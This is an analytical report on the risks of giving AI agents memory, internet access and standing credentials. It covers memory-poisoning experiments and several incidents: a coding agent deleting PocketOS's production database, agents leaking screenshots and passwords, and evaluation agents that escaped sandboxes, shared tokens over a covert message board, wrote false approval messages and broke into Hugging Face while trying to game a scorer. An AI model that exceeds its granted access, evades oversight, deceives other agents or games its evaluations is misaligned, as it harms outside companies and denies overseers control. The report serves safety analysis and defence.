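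Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model, with an attack success rate of 6.5%, and was more likely than the others to refuse explicitly. Claude users were still at risk, however. The researchers took 25 attacks that had worked in the experiment and tried them on the live Claude website, where 24 planted the memory. They got the same result on ChatGPT's website. These results overstate how often attacks succeed in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

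Better instructions helped, though unevenly. With one set, Kimi K2.6's rate of saving false conversational memories fell from 95% to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted to the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none in either case.

Zhang and colleagues tested complete personal agents with memory and access to a working email server. In each case, the agent routinely processed an inbox containing one malicious email among harmless ones. An attack succeeded if the agent saved a false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a new session as a result. On 56 cases set aside for testing, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6.

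Those rates apply to memories that the researchers already knew would work if the agent saved them. They started with 200 candidates, inserted each one directly into an agent's memory, and kept the 108 that changed its behavior. An arbitrary false memory would probably be less effective, but a real attacker could screen memories the same way on a private copy of the agent.

Personal agents often check email on a schedule while the user is away, and many of these checks produce no message. In a chat, the user might at least notice the assistant mention that it had saved something. Neither experiment measures how often attackers try this on real users.

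### Public notes as memory

Evaluators usually give each test run a clean machine so one run can't affect the next. In July 2026, AI agents at the UK AI Security Institute got around this separation by leaving notes on the public internet.

AISI found that one agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and followed. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of AISI's technical report, the first agent put an access token for its GitHub account in a public document. Agents in separate runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository as a message board. iTnews reports that the agent, a copy of Mythos 5, leaked the credentials so that others could use them.

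AISI gave these agents internet access but no memory between runs. The agents gained memory by posting notes to a website that anyone can read and write to, since wiping the machine that posted a note doesn't remove the note. AISI had to work with GitHub to clean up what the agents had left.

One of the agents that recovered the token was GPT-5.6 Sol, made by a different company. Chaos Labs reports that Sol used the inherited account and then exposed a malicious server from its test machine. This was apparently the only Sol run with unsanctioned actions, so Sol's 3% rate may partly reflect what Mythos 5 left behind, and might have been zero if Sol had run alone.

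In its attempt to get malicious code accepted, Mythos 5 also wrote a false record for other AI systems. Willison reproduces a diagram from the technical report that shows this record, a message made to look like it came from a bot. In it, Mythos 5 told the next AI agent that the code change had been approved and was waiting to be merged. Like "migration verified", the message was a short status line with no evidence attached, but Mythos 5 wrote it to mislead.

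### When memory prevents mistakes

Forgetting causes failures too. The assistant in *When Agents Remember Too Much* recalls that a deadline has changed and drafts an email to the right person. Without memory, it would have missed the change. In Shapira and colleagues' study, Ash recognized an impostor in one chat channel and refused to cooperate. The impostor then opened a new private channel. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, accepted the false identity, and deleted its own memory files on request. A warning that carried over between channels might have prevented this.

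*The Envelope Layer* (2026) shows that an agent's memories can strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. The attack it tested succeeded 40% of the time when agents had no memory of it. Implanting a memory that the attack had failed before cut the rate to 6.2%, while implanting a memory that it had succeeded raised the rate to 81.2%. When agents had both memories, the rate was 41% to 44%. Each figure comes from only 80 trials, but the drop and the rise are far too large to be chance.

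Wang and colleagues provide broader evidence that memory can reduce errors. They ran three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, and let the agents build up experience over ten rounds. Agents that stored full records of past attempts succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with about 41% for a plain agent without records. Agents that stored lessons instead of records succeeded on 49%. The most successful agents, at 59.9%, kept the records, generated new guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards.

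The average includes some bad results. On household tasks, a lesson-storing method called ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 70.4% to 88%. With Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model on these tasks, the same method was associated with a fall from 29.3% to 7.2%. One possible reason is that a model that often fails also draws worse lessons from its failures, and memory then makes it repeat its mistakes.

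Full records seem safer than conclusions because the agent can review what happened in a later session and judge again. For the migration, the agent could save the comparison's output along with the note, and in the next session it could see that the comparison had stopped halfway. Full records leave more text to store and read, which is why agents shorten their notes.

Records also help investigators, but they have to be stored where the agent can't change them. Chaos Labs reports that AISI reviewed 212,840 messages from its 122 runs to establish what the agents had done. The agents' own notes would have been a poor substitute, since one agent had edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

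Memory can also hold a user's limits, such as "never spend more than $50 without asking". The user then doesn't have to repeat the limit, but the limit is still only an instruction, and the agent may drop the number when it next shortens its notes.

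## Standing credentials

An agent that has lost its note about a $50 limit may still be logged in to the shop. The note only influenced what the agent tried to do, but the shop's response depends on the login, because a credential makes other systems accept a request as coming from someone allowed to make it.

Systems that accept standing credentials don't check whether the reason behind a request is true. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how Railway, a cloud hosting company, handles requests from software: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". A mutation is a request that changes data. An agent that wrongly identifies a database as unused can delete it as easily as an engineer who has checked.

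### From consent to action

Suppose a user wants an agent to manage a work calendar. The agent's software sends the user to the calendar company's website, which lists the permissions the agent needs, such as reading and changing events. If the user agrees, the company issues a token, a string of characters that the software attaches to each later request. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine and covers the requested action before carrying it out. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, works roughly like this.

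Two months later, a colleague emails to say that she might have to miss Thursday's meeting. The agent misreads this as a cancellation and sends a request to delete the event for all 40 people invited. The service receives a valid token that covers changing events, but not the email, so it deletes the meeting. The user had consented only to changes in general, two months earlier.

The damage a mistake like this can do depends on the token's scope, lifetime and revocation. Scope is what the token covers, and a company can limit it by place (one calendar), by operation (adding events but not deleting them) or both. Lifetime is how long the token works before it expires. Revocation means canceling the token early, so the service stops accepting it.

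Revocation works only if somebody knows that the token exists and bothers to cancel it, so an expiry date is a safeguard in case nobody does. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked*, repeating figures from the security company GitGuardian, reports that 64% of secrets first leaked in 2022 still worked in 2025.

### Authority inherited from the surroundings

An agent may be able to use more credentials than the token its user grants it. If it runs with a programmer's permissions, it can read files that contain keys and use any command-line tool that is already logged in. It can also read environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs and which often include passwords. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) calls this ambient authority. The agent gets it from the place where it runs, usually without anyone deciding to grant it.

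McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, argues that a carefully scoped agent identity therefore covers only part of what an agent can do, since any other key it finds lets it act as someone else. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed keys, so the company benefits if people worry about this. But its data suggest that there are plenty of keys to find. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* covers 6,943 machines compromised in a wave of credential theft. They held 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each. Deleting a key from one file would often leave others. (These machines aren't a random sample, since attackers had already got into them.)

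Goel tested how an agent running on GPT-5.1 handles inherited secrets. The agent could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start automated jobs. In one scenario, the environment variables contained secrets that the task didn't require, and the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample, and a true rate of 75% would still produce ten out of ten about 6% of the time. But even 75% would be far too high for anyone relying on the agent to leave the secrets alone. Goel tried removing the secrets from the environment, a remedy that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

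An agent can also use the authority of credentials it doesn't hold. A pipeline that automatically tests and publishes new code often has its own production credentials. An agent in a sandbox without credentials may still be able to edit a script that the pipeline runs, then start the pipeline. Goel calls this privilege amplification. Someone who found no credentials in the sandbox might wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't affect production.

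### The confused deputy

A program's authority becomes more dangerous when people who lack that authority can influence how the program uses it. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone else leads it to use its authority for the wrong purpose.

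*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, places confused deputy attacks at the stage where agents gain tools. An agent that can read a mailbox and send messages has authority that a chat assistant lacks, and a stranger can try to misuse that authority through prompt injection.

A confused deputy problem can arise without an outside attacker. Goel describes a company assistant that uses a single account with access to all the company's source code. An employee who isn't allowed to see a project can ask the assistant to summarize it. The request doesn't identify the employee to the code server, so the server checks only the assistant's permissions, which allow access.

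One solution is an on-behalf-of token, which carries the permissions of the person asking, so the server would refuse the employee's request. This helps less against hidden instructions. If the user is allowed to read the mailbox, the token also lets the agent read it when it mistakes a stranger's instructions for the user's.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records.

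*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account of Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway. It searched for the Railway token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

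Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. He says he didn't know it also authorized every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting production volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has full control. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that the process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious, so PocketOS ended up with one that covered its whole account. The two claims may be compatible. The limits Abdelwahab lists all restrict where a token works, whereas Crane needed to restrict what it could do. With a token confined to staging, the production database would probably have survived. But a token for managing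 the production site's domains would have needed access to production, and might still have been able to delete the volume.

The backups seemed to disappear too. Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and Crane quotes its documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

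Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed the following Monday that the data had been recovered. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. So using the token could not destroy every copy of the data, but it could still disrupt dozens of small companies for a weekend.

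Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rule against destructive commands the user hadn't requested. This may be right, but a model's explanation of its own past behavior is weak evidence, and Live Science notes that agents can be sycophantic. The rule was only an instruction, like the code freeze at Replit. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the API had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident.

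### Leaked screenshots and passwords

The PocketOS agent used a credential to destroy something. Two cases reported later in 2026 involved disclosure instead, which is harder to undo.

Developers often ask a coding agent to show how a page looked before and after a change. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, reports that agents could not attach these pictures to proposed code changes on GitHub because its command-line program could add text but not images. The agents instead created new public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images in these repositories, from developers at over 300 organizations. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the images included billing records.

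GitHub accepted the uploads because the agent was using a developer's login, which normally allows creating public repositories. The login carried the developer's own permissions, which went well beyond what the agent's job required. The developers saw the pictures they had asked for and had little reason to wonder where the agent had put them. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub account would have missed it.

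In November, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review and read all of the computer's environment variables, exposing live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the exposed secrets included production passwords and tokens for human resources systems.

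This case qualifies the earlier point that reading does almost no harm. Reading a file doesn't change it, but whatever the agent reads goes into its history, which the harness sends to the model and may also log. Once a password reaches the wrong place, it is no longer secret, and the company has to replace it everywhere. Replacing it after the first session would not have been enough, because the assistant could have read the new password in the second.

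### A 90-day token and a 15-minute token

Suppose a hosting company's customer uses an agent to add web addresses for its own clients. The customer could give the agent a token that lasts 90 days and covers every operation on the account. Or, for each task, the customer's software could issue a new token that lasts 15 minutes and covers only adding an address. The table shows which misleading requests the hosting company would still carry out.

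| Request | 90-day token, every operation | 15-minute token, adding addresses only |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a live database that it takes for a test copy | Carried out | Refused |
| The agent adds an address for a client after wrongly recording that the client has paid | Carried out | Carried out |
| The agent misspells an address | Carried out | Carried out |
| The agent adds 5,000 addresses in ten minutes because of a faulty loop | Carried out | Carried out, unless a separate limit applies |
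| Another agent finds the token in a file three weeks later and adds an address | Carried out | Refused |

The narrow token stops the agent from using the wrong operation. It does nothing about the right operation used for a false reason.

Some invented numbers show how much that could matter. Say the agent makes 10,000 requests over the 90 days and 2% of them mislead, which makes 200. Of these, 150 add an address wrongly and cost $20 each to put right. The other 50 attempt something else, such as a deletion, and would cost $2,000 each:

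broad token: 150 × $20 + 50 × $2,000 = $103,000

narrow token: 150 × $20 = $3,000

The narrow token stops only a quarter of the misleading requests but prevents 97% of the loss. If the agent's job were to delete old databases, though, a single false belief about which ones were old could ruin the company, even with a token limited to that operation.

A token's lifetime matters mainly when the token is left where someone else can find it. Someone who found a copied token at a random moment in a 90-day period could use it if it lasted the full 90 days. If it lasted only 15 minutes, the chance that it was still valid would be 1 in 8,640, the number of 15-minute periods in 90 days. A short lifetime helps much less while the agent is working. The deletion at PocketOS took 9 seconds, so a new 15-minute token covering every operation would have been enough to delete the database.

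A short lifetime also adds little protection if the harness can renew the token without anyone's approval. The agent then has a standing credential in practice, although renewal doesn't widen the token's scope.

### Separate identities for agents

In the screenshot leak, GitHub's records listed employees as the creators of the repositories. If each agent had its own account, an investigator could tell the agent's actions from the employee's, and the company could revoke the agent's access without locking the employee out. The company could also give the agent fewer permissions than the person it works for.

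The US standards agency NIST started exploring this in February 2026 with a concept paper from its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the premise is that companies should treat agents as identifiable entities in their identity systems, rather than as anonymous automation that shares credentials. The paper consists largely of open questions, including whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

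A fixed identity makes it easier to follow one agent's record over months, while a separate identity for each task makes it easier to limit what the agent can do at any given time. A company could combine the two by giving the agent a permanent name and temporary permissions.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes the NCCoE's demonstration project as still planned. NIST has since published *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August, which argues that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

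Guidance on tokens in general is more developed. NIST (2026) finalized guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They cover how agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). Narrow delegation is probably most advanced in payments, with single-use tokens and signed mandates.

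Some companies have built narrower delegation without waiting for a standard. Railway now offers a server through which agents can manage projects. Users log in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects to share. The tokens are short-lived and are not kept on the user's disk, so this design would have left no Railway token in a file for PocketOS's agent to find. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

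A separate identity helps only if the agent uses it. Even if the PocketOS agent had had its own account with permission to change only staging, Railway would still have accepted the token from the file. McDaniel therefore recommends sandboxes and fixed checks on what the agent can access, in addition to better-managed credentials.

### Why people still grant broad credentials

Narrow credentials interrupt work. Goel acknowledges that they can complicate workflows, need extra infrastructure and leave the agent less able to act alone. Suppose an agent does 60 small tasks a day, each needs five permissions, and a person takes 20 seconds to consider each permission. The person would spend 100 minutes a day on 300 requests, and the agent was supposed to save much of that time.

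To avoid repeated permission prompts, Claude Code users can choose "Don't Ask Again", which saves the approved command and gives the agent lasting permission to run it. If the command contains a password, the saved file does too, and some developers have published that file along with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials across 1,994 public repositories. Not all of them were in that file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mentions others in version history and in agents' chat transcripts.

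Software could issue most narrow tokens automatically, as in the 15-minute example, and a person would decide only on unusual ones. This works well for a task with known steps, such as adding a web address, but less well for "find out why the site is slow", because nobody knows beforehand whether the agent will need the logs, the database or the network settings. Whoever writes the rules will either allow too little, which stops the work, or allow everything the agent might need.

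Guessing an agent's permissions too narrowly wastes time and can also lead the agent to look for workarounds. The PocketOS agent started looking for a token after a credential problem. The agents that published screenshots had a tool that couldn't attach images, and the assistant that exposed passwords had failed to find a file. OpenAI found that its models probed their environment most when the expected tools or access were missing. Narrow tokens will lead to more denied requests, so agents may look for broader keys more often. A company that narrows an agent's token but leaves old keys on the same machine could have more incidents like the one at PocketOS.

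## How the affordances combine: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill that OpenAI was giving them. They did it partly with access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI had given the agents neither the tokens nor an internet connection.

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest known case of cheating on a test becoming an attack on an outside company. Code execution, internet access, persistent memory and standing credentials all contributed. The published accounts don't mention the agents paying for anything.

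### What ExploitGym asks for

A model that can find a flaw in a program can't necessarily use it to break in. ExploitGym, a benchmark that academic researchers published in May 2026, measures how well models exploit flaws. In each task, the model must exploit a previously reported flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, to retrieve a flag. The best model in the paper's early results, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

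OpenAI's agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw. But an agent could also get the correct flag another way, such as by finding it in somebody else's solution. That would be a gamed output, because the flag would match but wouldn't show that the model could exploit anything.

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 (22%) of the tasks. Some tasks may have no legitimate solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI.

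If the same share applies to tasks, about 270 to 360 of them are impossible, which is more than 198. Either the estimate is too high or some of the recorded correct answers came from cheating. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so it couldn't have detected cheating.

Most of the trouble came from the unsolved tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they later set up. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task (93/198 compared with 7/700).

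### From a package service to Hugging Face's servers

OpenAI gave each agent a container for running code and access to Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network with a connection to the internet. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyberattack filters to measure the models' full ability. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for several days.

At first, all the agents used the same credential for the package service, which let them save files there as well as download packages. Those files remained after each run ended, so agents that were supposed to be isolated could share information across runs. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. According to OpenAI, they didn't need to exploit any vulnerability to do this.

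OpenAI rebuilt the service on July 6, which erased the messages, and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. By July 8, the agents had found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt service. The research model behind most of this activity had been in training while the first message board existed, so its habit of leaving messages may have persisted after the board was erased.

Early on July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service and reached the public internet through it. OpenAI's other network controls worked in at least one case. On July 9, they blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. The agent then reached the internet through the package service.

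The same day, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. This gave them a more flexible internet connection and a place to work from outside OpenAI's network. Modal said the agents had not compromised its own platform.

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It confirmed that they allowed changes to the users' accounts, then posted the tokens on the message board, making them available to every agent that read it.

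**Production systems.** On July 11, agents used those accounts to get into Hugging Face's own servers, where they found more powerful credentials. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a single server process, they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together). By July 13, they had run code on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data into public datasets.

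Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, by Hugging Face's count, and that most of them failed. But an agent that can try thousands of things doesn't need a high success rate. Even a 1% success rate would have meant about 176 successful actions.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Its security team detected the intrusion with help from AI. When the team then asked commercial models to analyze the attack, safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

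### Two months of warning signs

The first known attempt to misuse the package service in this way came on May 8, during a task unrelated to hacking tests. An agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the service and failed.

On May 26, agents succeeded. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. Also on May 26, OpenAI agents in an unrelated training workload found six exposed Hugging Face tokens belonging to strangers and used them to create a repository on the site. These events happened more than six weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI had not yet connected them.

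By June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run had gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to that evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

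It continued until the agents' heavy use crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI then found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

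Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents gaining administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure that day. In a separate run, a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. This was another case of one agent gaining access through something another had stored. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

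The June 27 alert was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. It came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and the responders had correctly identified the evaluation and the service involved. But the activity was still inside OpenAI's research environment. Someone who judged it by the damage so far, and not by what the agents might reach next, could reasonably have thought it was minor.

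### The METR and Redwood investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which together covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to 13. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

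OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 would be 6% and the 700 would be 3.5%. But of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Reading the board may have persuaded them, although agents that found it were often already looking for a way to cheat.

The board also let work continue after an agent ran out of time. The agent that started the work gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to the new agent.

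Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. A few considered it, and one of them thought it had no way to report the problem, although it didn't look for one.

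### Solutions or the scorer

OpenAI and the investigators weigh the agents' motives differently. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions. In its August account, it still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An agent could have several reasons. When the model assigned each agent one main reason, about 60% were trying to learn how the scorer worked and about 30% were looking for solutions or records.

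Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting the flags would have earned them full marks, but some had read the ExploitGym paper, and they came to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Many agents then worked on ways to mislead the scorer, though they rarely seemed interested in deceiving people.

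OpenAI's August account also reports that this belief kept agents working on Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, and that the extra work did not improve their score. The agents' mistaken belief that a check existed led to a serious break-in at Hugging Face.

The two explanations may fit different stages. On July 8, agents were asking one another for test material from Hugging Face, which looks like a search for answers. The rush on July 11 seems to have been mainly about the scorer. The investigators' percentages are rough because they didn't have time to check the classifications closely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

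If the agents were mainly looking for solutions, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would have removed much of their reason to go there. If they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, hundreds of them might have gone there anyway. Telling them that the scorer checked only the flag might have prevented the attack, but then they would probably have submitted answers that gamed the scorer, and OpenAI would have overestimated its models' hacking skill. Using only solvable tasks in the test would have helped in either case.

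The investigators were also limited in what they could examine. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13 and agreed to seven questions, so the investigation left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

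### Removing one affordance at a time

We can see what each affordance contributed by imagining the incident without it. The table and the paragraphs after it are inferences from the published accounts, not experimental results. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model, so outsiders can't repeat the incident under different conditions.

| Removed | What would probably have stopped | What might have continued |
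|---|---|---|
| Code execution | The whole chain, and the test with it | Wrong answers in text |
| Package service | The July route to the internet, and both message boards | Attempts to escape by other routes |
| Shared storage | The exchange of tokens, tools and notes | Break-ins by single agents |
| Internet access | Everything done to Hugging Face | Cheating and break-ins inside OpenAI |
| Exposed user tokens | The route the agents took on July 11 | Attempts from newly registered accounts |
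| Powerful credentials on Hugging Face's servers | Much of the spread between systems | The first intrusion |

A model has to run an exploit to show that it works, so removing code execution isn't a realistic fix. The package service, Artifactory, was easier to do without. OpenAI could have installed the necessary packages in each container beforehand, and it did remove Artifactory from this research environment after the incident.

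One agent's direct connection failed on July 9, which is the best evidence that, with the package service removed, the remaining controls would have stopped that agent at least for a while. It might still have found another flaw. In May, other agents had reached outside sites through a separate service that gave some tasks limited web access.

OpenAI withdrew the shared credential in early July, but the agents had a new board within about two days because the service still let them write messages that others could read. To isolate them, OpenAI would have had to remove every place where one agent could write and another could read, which is much harder than withdrawing one credential.

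Without any shared storage, the attack on Hugging Face would most likely have been slower and much smaller, or perhaps would not have happened. There would probably still have been some risk, because two agents broke out of their sandboxes independently on July 9, and a single agent both found the exposed tokens and got the first secrets out of Hugging Face's servers. That agent might have got this far alone, but it had started looking for tokens in response to a request on the board, and a different agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. A lone agent would also have had to do everything before its own budget ran out.

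Without the exposed tokens, the agents would have lost time, but one successful account registration might have been enough. Hugging Face is open to the public, and agents were already trying to register their own accounts on July 10, although the site rejected some of them as bots. The production credentials the agents found afterwards probably mattered more than the tokens, because those credentials turned access to a few servers into control of several clusters. As with the token at PocketOS, the harm depended on how much a credential allowed the wrong agent to do.

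The attack also depended on how long the agents could keep running. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process ended them. Activity on the board fell sharply, well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Those agents still downloaded Hugging Face's source code on July 13. The shutdown reduced the attack but didn't end it, partly because the remaining agents could still get the credentials from the board.

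Removing internet access would have protected Hugging Face completely and left the test usable, which is not true of any other affordance in the table. It would not have protected OpenAI, because the agents could still attack its research network from the inside.

### What the agents could reach

On July 7, the agents had been granted only the ability to run code and install packages. Four days later, they had also acquired a message board, an internet connection, a base on somebody else's cloud application and credentials for Hugging Face's production servers. Anyone who had estimated the possible harm from the two granted affordances would have missed nearly all of what happened.

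The main lesson seems to be that harm depends on everything a system can reach, including what it can acquire. This is the idea behind the "reachable capabilities" that Sharkey and colleagues described in 2024. But the idea may be of little use before an incident. Almost every computer is connected to others, so a sufficiently skilled agent can in principle reach nearly anything, and nobody can work out what to fix from a list that includes everything. Nobody could have predicted on July 7 that the agents would attack Hugging Face through flaws that its own engineers didn't know about.

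The agents could reach the package service, which had an internet connection, and OpenAI's logs showed agents using it to get online in May. Blocking that route would have protected Hugging Face, Modal's customer and any other company the agents might have chosen, so nobody needed to predict the targets. A company could start by checking what each tool it gives its agents is connected to. Willison notes that Artifactory's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, so relying on the service as a barrier was risky even though its flaws weren't yet public.

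What a system can reach also depends on its model. Tens of thousands of agents had similar tools, and only a small share found the board. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to take part, according to OpenAI's technical report. A weaker model in the same sandbox might never have escaped. A company that switches to a stronger model should therefore reassess what the system can reach, even if no settings change.

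Nor does reach explain why the agents attacked anyone. OpenAI's training had rewarded some cheating and probing, as in the copied software library and the changed timestamp. OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up on a task. Some other models did give up. The ExploitGym paper, as Willison quotes it, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw wasn't exploitable. On an impossible task, that is the right answer, but ExploitGym gives no credit for it. (Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company in one of Anthropic's tests, so a model that gives up on one task may not give up on another.)

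If the agents had stopped when their tasks looked impossible, the same affordances would have done no harm. But it is hard to be sure that every one of tens of thousands of agents will stop, and a single agent was enough to find the tokens. That is a good reason to start by limiting what agents can reach, and to work on their behavior as well.

### Was it an outlier?

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It adds that the models ran without production safeguards, and that in early experiments those safeguards made OpenAI's models far less likely to compromise outside infrastructure.

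This has some merit. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the test required it to hack. Few customers will launch tens of thousands of agents at once with the filters off. In late July, OpenAI said its review had found no other activity from its models of the same scale or severity.

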